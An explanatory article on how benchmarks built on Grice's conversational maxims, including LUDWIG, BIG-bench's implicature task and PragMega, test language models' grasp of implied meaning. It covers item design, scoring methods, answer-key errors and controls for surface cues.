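# Testing whether large language models grasp implicature: how benchmarks based on Grice's maxims are built and what they measure

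## Implicature, Grice's maxims and the parts of a test question

An implicature is something a speaker conveys by an utterance without literally saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* opens with an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Barb says only that she has to work, but she conveys that she is not going to the party. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same answer would have conveyed that she was going to work. The difference between saying and conveying also affects how people judge her. If Barb knows that she has no work to do, she has lied. If she does have to work but knows that she is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without saying anything false.

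Linguists call the study of such meanings pragmatics. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether large language models, programs trained to predict text, can work out what Barb means as well as what she says. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and many take their categories from the philosopher Paul Grice's paper *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which goes back to lectures he gave at Harvard in 1967.

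### The cooperative principle and the four maxims

Grice thought that words such as "and", "or" and "some" mostly mean the same in ordinary talk as the symbols logicians use for them. He argued that they seem to differ because people neglect the general conditions that govern conversation. People who talk to each other usually share some purpose, even in casual chat, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle, and he placed four more specific expectations under it, the maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner.

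Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker gives as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more information, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and is reluctant to write it.

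Under the maxim of quality, a speaker tries to say what is true, and avoids saying what he believes is false or lacks adequate evidence for. Suppose a man says, "X is a fine friend," after X, a close friend, has betrayed his secret to a business rival. His audience knows about the betrayal and takes him to mean the opposite.

The maxim of relation is the shortest: "Be relevant." In one example, someone at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X an old bag, and after an appalled silence another guest remarks on the delightful weather. The second guest implies that the insult should not be discussed further. Grice admitted that the maxim's short wording hid questions he found exceedingly difficult, including what kinds of relevance there are and how people may legitimately change the subject.

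Manner concerns how speakers express themselves. They should be brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. If a reviewer writes that Miss X produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home", rather than that she sang it, the reviewer implies that her singing was dreadful.

Grice thought these expectations also applied outside language. For example, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

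### Working out an implicature

To work out an implicature, a hearer draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context and background knowledge, and assumes that the speaker has access to all of this too. Grice gave a general pattern for the reasoning. For Barb's answer it runs like this:

1. Barb has said that she has to work.
2. Alan has no reason to think that she has stopped cooperating, so he takes her remark to bear on his question.
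3. It bears on his question only if she thinks that work will keep her from the party.
4. Barb knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from thinking it.
5. She therefore intends him to conclude, or is at least willing to let him conclude, that she is not going.

Hearers often grasp the point at once. Grice allowed for this, requiring only that an argument of this kind be available to replace the intuition. If there is no such argument, the extra meaning comes from the words themselves, as when "therefore" suggests that one thing follows from another. So the theory explains what would justify Alan's conclusion but leaves open how a listener or a program reaches it.

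The third step is the most open to objection. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do. The usual explanation is that a speaker who could have made the stronger statement with "all" would have made it. But "several athletes smoke" is also stronger than "some athletes smoke", and hardly anyone takes a speaker who says "some" to be denying "several". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this objection, arguing that the same reasoning yields implicatures that do not exist and looks sound only because we already knew the right conclusion.

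The reasoning can also support too many interpretations. In Grice's first example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker may mean that the friend is the sort of person to yield to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepted that the content of an implicature may be an open list of such explanations. The writer of a multiple-choice question has to pick one explanation, include it among the options and mark it as correct.

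### Flouting, generality and cancellation

Barb observes the maxims, because her answer is relevant once Alan supplies the missing link. The teacher, the betrayed friend and the reviewer each break a maxim so openly that the hearer, still assuming cooperation, looks for a meaning that explains the breach. Grice called this flouting and distinguished it from quietly violating a maxim, which misleads the hearer. He also described speakers who opt out ("my lips are sealed") and speakers who cannot follow one maxim without breaking another. For example, someone who does not know which town a friend lives in can only answer "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less than the questioner needs and conveys that the speaker does not know the town.

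Listeners cannot always tell from the words alone whether a speaker is observing a maxim or violating it. Bjorkman's textbook chapter *Pragmatics and the Cooperative Principle* describes a student who answers an invitation with "I have a term paper due on Monday." The reply is true, but the student has time to spare and simply does not want the company. It violates the maxim of relation because the student hopes the other person will draw a false conclusion from it. The same sentence would be an ordinary refusal if the student had no time to spare.

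Implicatures also differ in how much they depend on context. Barb's is particularised, because it depends on Alan's question and on the fact that she cannot work and be at a party at once. A generalised implicature arises in almost any context. For example, "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally conveys that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister, and "some" normally conveys "not all". Linguists call the second a scalar implicature, since the speaker has chosen the weaker of two words on a scale. Context can change even a generalised implicature. If Fred asks Gina whether she knows that all athletes smoke, and she answers that some do, she conveys that she does not know about the rest. The distinction matters for testing because a model could in principle learn a generalised implicature as a fact about a word, but "I have to work" implies nothing about a party without Alan's question.

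Neither kind of implicature is an entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In Bjorkman's example, "Jennice and Alice have both read War and Peace" entails that Jennice has read it, so a speaker who adds "but Jennice hasn't" contradicts herself. Barb, however, can add "But I might be able to leave early" without contradicting herself, and a speaker can follow "Some athletes smoke" with "Indeed, all do". These additions cancel the implicature explicitly. Context can also cancel an implicature without any added words. Grice's later definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), counts an implicature as cancellable if the same words would not carry it in some situations. Cancellation is possible because an implicature depends on assumptions about the speaker, and new information can remove those assumptions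 without making anything she said false.

The test has exceptions. Suppose someone asks whether Tom is 65 or blind, and a speaker replies "Tom is 65." She may well mean to convey that he is one or the other, but her reply also entails this, so she cannot take it back without contradicting herself.

### Why the categories are in dispute

Grice doubted that the maxim of quantity needed its second half, the ban on saying too much, because relevance might already cover it. Later linguists in his tradition, the neo-Griceans, revised the maxims. Laurence Horn replaced quantity, relation and manner with two principles, which are to say as much as you can and to say no more than you must. Stephen Levinson kept a similar pair and added a third principle, that unusual wording suggests an unusual situation. For example, "She got the machine to stop" suggests that she did not stop it in the usual way.

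Relevance theory, developed by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, replaces Grice's maxims with a single principle. In the theory's technical sense, an utterance is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. Hearers expect an utterance to be relevant enough to be worth that effort. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber nonetheless present the theory as an attempt to work out one of Grice's central claims, that human communication essentially involves expressing and recognising intentions.

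A benchmark writer doesn't have to settle the theoretical dispute, but does have to decide which maxim an utterance belongs under. Suppose a student asks when an assignment is due, and the professor replies that the date is in the syllabus. Bjorkman classifies this under quantity, because the professor withholds the information, but adds that it probably also flouts relation, because the professor has not answered the question. Grice himself appeals to both relevance and clarity in the same sentence when he explains the prison remark.

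It isn't clear that language models can help sort test questions by maxim. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) presents a model of interpretation in which a language model judges which maxims a speaker has violated. Across the paper's three case studies, language models used as judges did better at intuitive judgements than at theoretical ones. So when a benchmark reports a higher score for quantity than for manner, part of the difference may come from how its writers classified borderline cases.

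### The parts of a multiple-choice item

Tests are a small part of what computer scientists have done with the maxims. Krause and Vossen (2024), in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, surveyed 78 papers from 1990 to 2024 and listed only three under benchmarks and datasets. Far more used the maxims as standards for how a machine should talk, when building or judging systems that write text or hold conversations. A test of implicature instead checks whether the machine understands what a speaker implies.

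An item is one test question with its context and answer options. The example below comes from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022).

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Nate is about to leave the house, and his wife points at a full bag of garbage |
| Utterance | "Are you going out?" |
| Question | What might she be trying to convey? |
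| Keyed answer | She wants Nate to take the garbage out |
| Literal option | She wants to know Nate's plans |
| Distractor built on association | She wants Nate to bring his friends over |
| Distractor built on overlapping words | She wants Nate to spend more time with the family |

The keyed answer is the one the test's writers count as right. Hu and colleagues note that it is "correct" only by a norm, since individuals vary widely in how they use and understand non-literal language. The literal option gives the literal reading, which takes the words at face value. A distractor is a wrong option written to attract a particular kind of mistake, here choosing an option because it is loosely associated with the story or resembles its wording. Researchers can therefore learn something about how a model went wrong from which wrong option it chose.

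An accuracy figure means little without two reference points, the chance level and the human baseline. The chance level is the average score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two, as in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022). A model that gets 60% right is ten points above chance with two options and thirty-five points above it with four. The human baseline is the score of people who answer the same items. Hu and colleagues collected answers from 374 people, who saw the questions in nearly the same format as the models did. Their test had 20 to 40 hand-written items for each phenomenon, so a single item changes the score for that phenomenon by 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

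Researchers then need a rule for deciding which option a model has chosen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In likelihood scoring, researchers use these probabilities to take the most probable option as the model's answer. Hu and colleagues gave each model the instructions, the story, the question and the numbered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and compared the probabilities of the tokens "1", "2", "3" and "4". A model may favour one number whatever the question, so the researchers made five versions of each item with the options in random order.

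Another form of likelihood scoring does not use numbered answers. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of scalar implicature, scores an interpretation by P(candidate | anchor), the probability of the interpreting sentence as a continuation of the original one. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so length and rare words lower the score regardless of meaning unless the researcher corrects for them.

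The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then match the text to an option. This is closer to ordinary use, lets the model reason before answering, and works even when a company does not disclose its model's probabilities. It also requires a rule for answers that are vague or fit no option.

A model's accuracy figure can depend on the method used to obtain its answers. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) uses the pragmatic task of Hu and colleagues to compare free generation, various probability scores, numerical ratings of each option, and a measure of text similarity. The models' answers shifted with the method, both within a single model and from one model to another.

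Even a sound scoring rule cannot show why a model preferred the right option. The model may have relied on a surface cue, a feature of the wording or format that points to the right option without any inference about the speaker. For example, the correct answer may regularly be the longest. In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of the item, such as the story or the question, and check whether the model can still find the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model given only the options reached 34% accuracy on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge on which guessing would earn 10%.

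## Indirect replies that mean yes or no: the LUDWIG test

The simplest tests of implicature use exchanges like Alan's and Barb's. One person asks a yes-or-no question, the other replies without saying "yes" or "no", and the model has to work out which answer the reply implies. Two such tests, LUDWIG and one in the BIG-bench collection, draw on the same dialogues. George and Mamidi gathered and annotated these by hand in *Conversational implicatures in English dialogue* (2019).

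### Where the dialogues came from

George and Mamidi first tried paying people online to invent dialogues. One worker received a situation, such as a television that had been on for a long time, and wrote a yes-or-no question about it. A second worker wrote an indirect answer and then stated what it meant. The task took a lot of imagination, and a poor question could lead to a poor answer. Somebody also had to check every reply for evasions such as "I don't know".

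George and Mamidi took about 500 dialogues from practice listening passages for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers that often checks whether they understand implied meanings. About 500 more came from film scripts. They picked out each question with the line that followed, dropped replies containing words like "yes" or "nope", and wrote out what the remaining replies implied. They describe the films as 45 animated ones, chosen for their simple dialogue, though their examples include the live-action *Lost in Translation*. They also added idioms and metaphors from the internet and some dialogues they wrote themselves.

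One of their examples shows how much a reply's meaning depends on the question. After "Have you cleared the table and washed the dishes?", the reply "I've cleared the table" implies that the dishes are still dirty. After "Am I in time for supper?", it implies that the questioner is late. George and Mamidi wrote such meanings out in full. Both count as "no" in a yes-or-no test, so a model that confused them would still get full marks.

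BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of some 200 tasks for language models, includes 492 of the dialogues, selected from 1,001. Its contributors kept only yes-or-no questions, removed the dialogues they found ambiguous, and then removed more until "yes" and "no" were equally common. Laura Ruis and colleagues, who built LUDWIG for *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, kept all 718 dialogues with a yes-or-no meaning. They used 600 as test items and set aside 118 as prompt examples.

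Ruis and colleagues argued that removing ambiguous replies defeats the purpose of the test, because every implicature is ambiguous to some degree and people usually understand it anyway. In one dialogue that BIG-bench left out, someone asks to borrow a hundred dollars and the other person asks whether this is supposed to be a joke. Everyone who rated that item for LUDWIG took the reply as a refusal. LUDWIG's raters scored 92.8% on the test items it shares with BIG-bench and 71.9% on the 189 that only LUDWIG has, so BIG-bench probably makes models look better than they are. Ruis and colleagues also doubted BIG-bench's human baseline. Its average rater scored about 82% and its best 100%, a gap that suggests careless rating, and its report does not explain how the answers were collected.

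The criticism is only partly convincing. The BIG-bench contributors may have removed some of the 189 items only to balance the yes and no answers, but they said they were also discarding factual errors. LUDWIG kept errors, including an item that lists "no" as the correct answer when the question is "Are you busy?" and the reply is "I'm drowning in work".

### Two sentences that differ in one word

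LUDWIG's scoring works like this. The researchers put each dialogue into a sentence that reports the question and the reply. In their main example, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he answers that he has to work. One version of the sentence ends with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". The model passes the item if it assigns the coherent version a higher probability:

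p(dialogue + "no") > p(dialogue + "yes")

Both versions begin in the same way, so the probability of the shared beginning cancels:

p("no" | dialogue) > p("yes" | dialogue)

Length and rare words therefore cannot distort the comparison, but a general preference for "yes" or "no" can. A model that assigns "no" a higher probability than "yes" after almost any sentence will pass almost every item on which "no" is correct.

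The rule is lenient because a model can pass even when some third word is more probable than either answer. To reduce the influence of wording, the researchers averaged results across six templates. Three read like ordinary sentences, and three put the question, response and meaning under labels. The researchers could not obtain probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they told those two models to write "yes" or "no". GPT-4 was therefore scored more strictly than the older models scored on probabilities.

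Twenty native English speakers also took the test. Each answered 150 items, which gave five answers per item. They averaged 86.2%, with individual scores from 82% to 92%. All five raters agreed with the key on 409 of the 600 items, but most raters disagreed with it on 70. Ruis and colleagues examined the 30 items on which at most one rater had chosen the keyed answer, and judged that 18 of them had the wrong key. Others, such as "Leave me alone!" in reply to "You don't remember them?", allowed more than one reading.

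The human baseline therefore partly measures how good the answer key is. A model that understood every reply perfectly would still be marked wrong on at least those 18 items, or 3% of the test. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, found more problems with the test items. In one, a parent who has been asked about finding another school for the children replies, "We're still shopping around." The key is "yes". In another, the question is whether a man ever fell back on a run, and the reply, "All the time, sir", answers it directly, so there is no implicature to recover. They also objected that film scripts and test passages are written to be understood by an audience and may not resemble real conversation, whereas Ruis and colleagues had described the dialogues as naturally occurring.

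### What the models scored

The first results, from 2022 and 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, scored between 51% and 61% with no solved examples in the prompt, when guessing would score 50%. With five examples, the best of them, GPT-3, reached 68.7%. Models further trained on dialogue did no better. Models trained to follow instructions, with a new instruction for each training example, did better. Several of these from OpenAI scored a little over 70% without examples, and GPT-4 scored about 82% with or without them.

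Ruis and colleagues concluded that this style of training matters for implicature. Their best evidence comes from a 52-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, tested before and after instruction training. Given five examples, it scored 65.1% before the training and 75.4% after. But the companies kept most details of their training secret, so nobody outside could test the explanation properly.

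Cohere's instruction-trained model rose from 60.2% to 72.8% after a single example. It still scored 72.0% when the researchers attached a random "yes" or "no" to that example, so the gain apparently came from showing the model what form the answer should take. However, the two base models in the same experiment lost about four points when all five examples had random answers.

GPT-4 reached the human average only with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include written reasoning and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. This raised its score from 82.0% to 86.5%. In one item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it." The keyed answer is "yes", because the reply implies that there is a bus, though an unreliable one. GPT-4 got this item wrong under all six prompt templates without reasoning and right under five of them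 with it. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score of text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, by seven points and GPT-3's by eight.

Ruis and colleagues also labelled some items by type. They found 47 generalised implicatures, such as "Some" in reply to "You know all these people?", and 94 particularised ones, such as "I've gotta get up early" in reply to an offer of a nightcap. The particularised ones were harder for people and for most models. The table gives accuracy on each type. Its first two rows are for two weak models, BlenderBot and T0. Their scores add up to exactly 100% on each type and hardly vary between templates, as would happen if one model always gave the same answer and the other always gave the opposite.

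| Who or what answered | Generalised | Particularised |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters), five examples | 76.1% | 44.3% |
| T0 (3 billion parameters), five examples | 23.9% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4, 30 examples | 86.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4, five examples with reasoning | 88.7% | 81.6% |
| People | 92.2% | 83.2% |

If that reading is right, a program that always gave the same one-word answer would get about 76% of the generalised items right. Several base models scored between 70% and 80% on them, which is well above the 50% expected from random guessing but no better than about what that program would get. Much of their apparent strength on generalised implicatures may therefore come from happening to favour the more common answer. This is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's gap between the two types, since it scored well above any constant answer on both. Reasoning cut that gap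 from about 14 points to 7, which makes sense if particularised items are the ones that require an unstated step, such as the one about late nights and early mornings.

### Prompting with Grice's maxims

Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, took the idea further by writing Grice's own pattern of reasoning into the prompt. In one of their two worked examples, Esther asks Juan whether he is going to Paul's party, and he replies that he has to work late. The reasoning follows much the same steps as Alan's about Barb. It describes cooperation as trying to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and it connects Juan's reply to the question with the background knowledge that work usually takes precedence over parties.

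The effect on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was large.

| Prompt | LUDWIG | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, without examples | 63% | 68% |
| A few solved examples | 71% | 77% |
| Examples with Gricean reasoning | 87% | 91% |

The model often supplied sensible background knowledge of its own. When it was asked about a man who "is as strong as an ox", its reasoning was that someone so strong could presumably walk. Kim and colleagues took the results to confirm that implicatures can be calculated in the way Grice required. They also argued that a model prompted like this understands implicatures, though they had adopted a behaviourist definition of understanding, which requires only that a response match the appropriate human one.

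The gain may not come from the maxims. Kim and colleagues did not try a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning without mentioning Grice, so reasoning of any kind could have produced it. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. Ruis and colleagues got 79.7% on LUDWIG from text-davinci-003 with five plain examples, and a reasoning prompt that mentioned cooperation and relevance but none of the other maxims raised that to 83.6%. The same model therefore gained 4 points in their study and 16 in Kim and colleagues'. Demonstrating Gricean reasoning also signals to the model that there is an implicature to find, which a listener in ordinary conversation has to notice unaided.

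Recent models can reason at length without such a demonstration, but the benefit on these items looks modest. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured gains from reasoning on LUDWIG of 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.2 for GPT-5, neither clearly different from zero.

### Changing the format

The likelihood tests above never showed the model the two candidate sentences, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", side by side. Text-davinci-002 did worse when Ruis and colleagues showed it both and asked which was coherent, although they had expected this to make the task easier. Without examples, its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 59.3% when the options were labelled A and B, to 53.9% when the labels were "one" and "two", and to 48.9% when the researchers scored the full text of each option as the answer. Five examples helped, but the model still scored at most 67.9%, compared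 with 80.5% in the original format.

The dialogue and the inference are the same in both formats, so the model presumably lost points on something else, such as telling two long, nearly identical sentences apart or matching its preference to a label. This was a small experiment with one now-obsolete model, but it is a reason to be careful with older multiple-choice results, because a model of that generation could fail the test while preferring the right interpretation under another scoring rule.

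Korde and Resnik ran into a similar problem when they repeated the LUDWIG experiment with newer models, scoring written answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89.0% with five examples and GPT-4 reached 86.1% with none. But Cohere's Command R+, given the original prompts without examples, averaged 50.8%, about what guessing would score, because of how some of the prompts were worded. The model scored between 72% and 86% under three of the templates. Under the other three, which began "Finish the following text:", it scored about 1% because it almost never wrote a "yes" or a "no" that the program could find. When Korde and Resnik added "with yes or no" to that instruction, the scores rose to about 80%.

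GPT-4o's scores still depended on wording when it had to answer in a fixed data format. It averaged 80.3% when the field for its true-or-false answer was named "answer_is_yes" and 70.2% when the field was named "implicature_value". The second name leaves unclear what "true" would mean, so the drop probably isn't entirely due to a weakness in GPT-4o.

They also worried that models may have seen the film scripts in training, a concern that applies to every recent score. The lines after a reply often show what the character meant, even though scripts don't label replies "yes" or "no". George and Mamidi published their annotated data online in 2019, so later models could have seen the answers too.

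### Half of the dialogue

Ruis and colleagues ran partial-input tests to see whether the items contained surface cues. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only the question or only the reply, and asked for a "yes" or "no" as before. GPT-4's results follow.

| What GPT-4 saw | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Reply only | 62.6% | 65.5% |
| Question only | 48.9% | 53.7% |

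GPT-4 evidently could not guess the answers from the questions alone. This is reassuring, because if questions of a certain kind usually had the answer "no", a model could exploit that pattern without reading any reply. Even the 53.7% is about what BlenderBot scored on the whole test, apparently by giving the same answer every time.

The reply alone was worth something. With five examples GPT-4 was 32 points above chance when it saw everything and 15.5 points above chance when it saw only the reply:

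(65.5 − 50) / (82.0 − 50) = 15.5 / 32 ≈ 48%

So GPT-4 achieved about half of its margin over guessing without seeing the question. The share drops to about 42% if the baseline is 53.4%, the apparent score for always giving the same answer, instead of 50%. Both figures compare averages, so they don't show that GPT-4 ignored the question on half of the items. The items it got right from the reply alone may not be the ones it got right with the whole dialogue.

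This isn't necessarily a flaw in the test either, because some replies make the answer clear without the question. "Do fish swim?" means "yes" whatever the question was, because the hearer knows that fish swim and sees that the speaker is pointing to something equally obvious. A person who overheard only the reply could work this out, but they would still be inferring what the speaker meant. "Let's hope so", which GPT-4 also got right when given only the reply, works in much the same way. For this reason, Ruis and colleagues treated success from the question alone as proof of a spurious cue, but success from the reply alone as only a possible sign of one.

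Rhetorical questions can't account for much of the effect, though, since Ruis and colleagues counted only 11 of them in the test. The tone of other replies is enough to suggest the answer. In one of George and Mamidi's TOEFL items, the question is whether someone was pleased with last week's convention, and the reply is "Nothing went as planned." Anyone who saw only the reply would guess "no" because it sounds negative. Even for "I have to work", "no" is a good guess, since people so often use work as an excuse.

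Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 relied on tone. In one item, a customer asks "Do you sell calculators?" and the shopkeeper replies that they are all sold out and will probably have no more for a few weeks. The answer marked correct is "yes", since the shop normally sells them. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered "no" under every prompt template, and Ruis and colleagues suggested that the reply's negative sentiment was the cause. Several other items that GPT-4 missed had the same pattern. But "no" is also a reasonable answer to a customer who wants a calculator today, so even these items are weaker evidence of reliance on tone than they seem.

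### More than two answers

A yes-or-no test also has no place for replies that fall in between. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) offers more choices. The benchmark has 14 tasks, ten of them on implicature, and about 28,000 items, most of them converted to multiple choice from older datasets. One of the implicature tasks uses Circa, a large collection of questions and indirect answers written by online workers. The model chooses between "yes", "no", "yes, subject to conditions", "in the middle" and "other".

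The extra labels are difficult for both models and people. In one example, someone asks a colleague, "Have you made dinner plans yet?", and the colleague replies, "I have reservations at the new French place." Llama 2, an open model from Meta, labeled this a conditional "yes", apparently treating the restaurant as a condition. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human answers agreed with the key at 0.68 on this task, compared with 0.83 when people only had to say whether an answer was direct or indirect.

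PUB also tests whether models rely on surface cues. In three of its tasks, the model chooses between two interpretations of a figurative sentence, once without a hint and twice with one. One hint explains why the right interpretation is right, and shares many words with it. The other explains the wrong interpretation and why it does not fit. Either hint is enough to settle the answer, but the models scored 20 to 25 points lower on average with the second. Sravanthi and colleagues suspected that the models were following the overlapping words. People's scores differed by only about one point between the two hints, which makes it less likely that the models did worse simply because an explanation of what a sentence does not mean is harder to use.

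## Wrong answers sorted by type: the PragMega maxims questions

A yes-or-no item has only one wrong answer, so it is hard to tell what caused a mistake. With four or five options, a writer can design each wrong one to match a different mistake, as in the item about Nate and the bag of garbage. That item comes from PragMega, a set of English tests that psychologists wrote to study people. Hu and colleagues gave language models seven of its tasks, including one in which every item shows a speaker breaking a maxim.

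### A test written to tell people apart

About ten years ago, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson of MIT set out to learn whether understanding implied meaning is one skill or several. Their colleague Olessia Jouravlev collected existing tasks and wrote many more, for a total of 20, according to MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*. If people who do well on irony also do well on indirect requests, the two tasks probably draw on the same ability. In *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* (2025), Sammy Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues found that the tasks fell into three groups, which depend on social conventions, on intonation and on knowledge of how the world works. Irony and indirect requests were both in the first group.

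This history affects what the human baseline means. The writers chose items to bring out differences between people, so they needed some that people would get wrong. Participants spent about eight hours on the whole set, and their instructions ended with a request to answer as quickly as possible, which Hu and colleagues removed for the models. The 374 people in the baseline almost certainly belong to the first sample of 376 in *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, an earlier version of the same study. Because they were asked to hurry, a model that beats them might still do worse than a careful reader.

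The seven tasks cover white lies, indirect speech, irony, maxims, metaphor, humour and coherence. Most items consist of a story of one to three sentences, a remark by a character and a question about what the character meant. In the humour task the model picks a punchline instead, and in the coherence task it decides whether two sentences belong together.

### What each option is meant to catch

In the maxims item that Hu and colleagues print, Leslie and Jane are talking in a coffee shop. Leslie saw Jane with a man the night before and asks who he was. Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The question is why Jane gave this answer.

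| Option | Label | Mistake it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| She does not want to discuss the topic that Leslie has raised | Correct | None |
| She thinks that it is the best latte in the town | Literal | Taking the remark at face value |
| The man who Leslie saw makes unbelievable lattes | Associative distractor | Joining up words from the story |
| A coffee break is not a good time to discuss men | Non-literal distractor | Looking past the words but finding the wrong meaning |

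The item closely resembles Grice's tea party example, where a guest responds to an insult to Mrs X with a remark about the weather. A program that simply matched words would get the item wrong, because the associative distractor repeats "man", "Leslie", "saw" and "unbelievable" from the dialogue, while the correct answer shares almost nothing with it except Leslie's name.

The labels don't always show how well someone reasoned, though. On Grice's account, a hearer assumes that Jane is cooperating and looks for a link between her reply and the question. "He's the barista" would provide that link, so someone who chose the associative distractor might have been reasoning this way but stopped too early. Someone who chose the last option has understood that Jane is declining to talk about the man and has only mistaken her reason. That is a much smaller error than thinking she is praising the coffee,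 but both are marked equally wrong in an accuracy score.

### Scoring and results

As with the item about Nate, Hu and colleagues took the most probable option number as the model's answer and put the options in five random orders, so a model that always preferred "1" would be right only about a quarter of the time. Every candidate is a single digit, so the calculation doesn't penalise long or oddly worded options. But a low score can still come from the format, because the model has to connect a number with an option. One of the models tested here, text-davinci-002, had lost accuracy on LUDWIG when it had to choose between labelled options.

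The seven models, all now obsolete, ranged from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to text-davinci-002, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed. The three smallest did no better than chance. The three strongest beat chance on every task, except that Tk-Instruct, with 11 billion parameters, did not beat it on the maxims. Flan-T5 XL did so with 3 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Both had been trained on well over a thousand tasks with written instructions.

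Models did worst on humour, irony and maxims. Hu and colleagues noted that the speaker violates the listener's expectations in all three, and suggested that the models might not represent those expectations as people do. That is plausible, but these tasks may also contain more items whose official answer is debatable.

On the maxims questions, people mostly chose the correct option, sometimes the literal one and rarely a distractor. Text-davinci-002 showed the same pattern but put more weight on the literal option than people did. Two weaker models, Tk-Instruct with 3 billion parameters and the small version of Flan-T5, put more probability on the literal option than on the correct one, while GPT-2 spread its probability about evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues concluded that the larger models' failures were unlikely to come from misunderstanding the words.

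The comparison with people is loose because the two sets of figures measure different things. For people, Hu and colleagues counted how many chose each option. For a model, they averaged the probabilities it assigned to the four option numbers. A model that gave the literal option 30% every time would get the same figure as a group in which 30% of people chose it, even if the model never picked that option as its answer.

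The distractors also revealed near misses that a right-or-wrong score would hide. In one item from the humour task, a customer buying a whole pie is asked whether to cut it into four pieces or eight, and the correct punchline is "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet." Text-davinci-002 chose the correct punchline only 55% of the time across the task. But its wrong answers strongly favoured slapstick endings, such as the attendant squirting whipped cream in the customer's face, which suggests it had some sense of what kind of ending a joke needs.

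### Taking the story away

To test how much the answers depended on context, Hu and colleagues deleted the stories and kept only the remark, the question and the options. They gave this version to the three strongest models and to 30 new people, who each answered 105 questions in about 20 minutes. They left out the humour and coherence tasks, which have no separate story to delete.

Accuracy fell most on irony, then on white lies and maxims, and less on indirect speech and metaphor. The order was similar for people and models. It makes sense because "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is sincere or sarcastic depending on whether the children in the back seat are fighting, while "I am getting cold" is a familiar way of asking someone to close a window. A listener can also use general knowledge about squirrels to understand a description of investors as "squirrels collecting nuts".

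A good reasoner should lose accuracy on the maxims items when the story is removed, because without Leslie's question, Jane's remark about the latte breaks no maxim and the literal option becomes sensible. The fall is therefore evidence that the models used the story, but not that they used it as Grice's hearer would, by seeing that the reply fails to answer the question. A model that merely associated awkward questions about men with evasion would also lose accuracy without the question.

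The deletion was also incomplete, because the options reveal much of the story. The four options in the latte item show that Leslie raised a topic, that she saw a man and that the women are on a coffee break, so a reader can guess what happened. An item about a broken vase reveals even more. The remaining remark is "The dog knocked it over", and one of the options says that Dan does not want his mother to be angry with him for breaking the vase.

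The wording of the options may also help models find the right answer. In four of the items that Hu and colleagues print, the right answer contains the words "does not want", as in Henry "does not want to get into trouble" and the father "does not want to listen to his kids' arguments". Only one wrong option in those four items contains the same words. Four items are too few to establish a pattern across the whole set, but if there is one, a model could exploit it without the story. Hu and colleagues did not run the obvious check, which is to give the models only the options.

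### Scrambling the story

In a second control, Hu and colleagues shuffled the text of the stories. One version changed only the order of the sentences. The other shuffled every word, including those in the character's remark, so that the vase story began "to happened Dan". Both versions left the instructions, the final question and the options intact.

The three models kept reasonable scores on most tasks, but clearly not on metaphor. Hu and colleagues linked this result to earlier evidence that language models often rely on which words are present and are less sensitive than people to how the words combine.

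For the maxims, this is the more worrying of the two controls. Grice's reasoning starts from who said what to whom. If a model can find Jane's motive when her reply and Leslie's question are scattered through a jumble of words, it is probably not reasoning that way. It may only need words about a man, words about coffee, and an answer option that mentions avoiding a topic. But this doesn't prove that the model uses the same method when the story is intact, since people who can read a sentence properly can often also guess its meaning from fragments.

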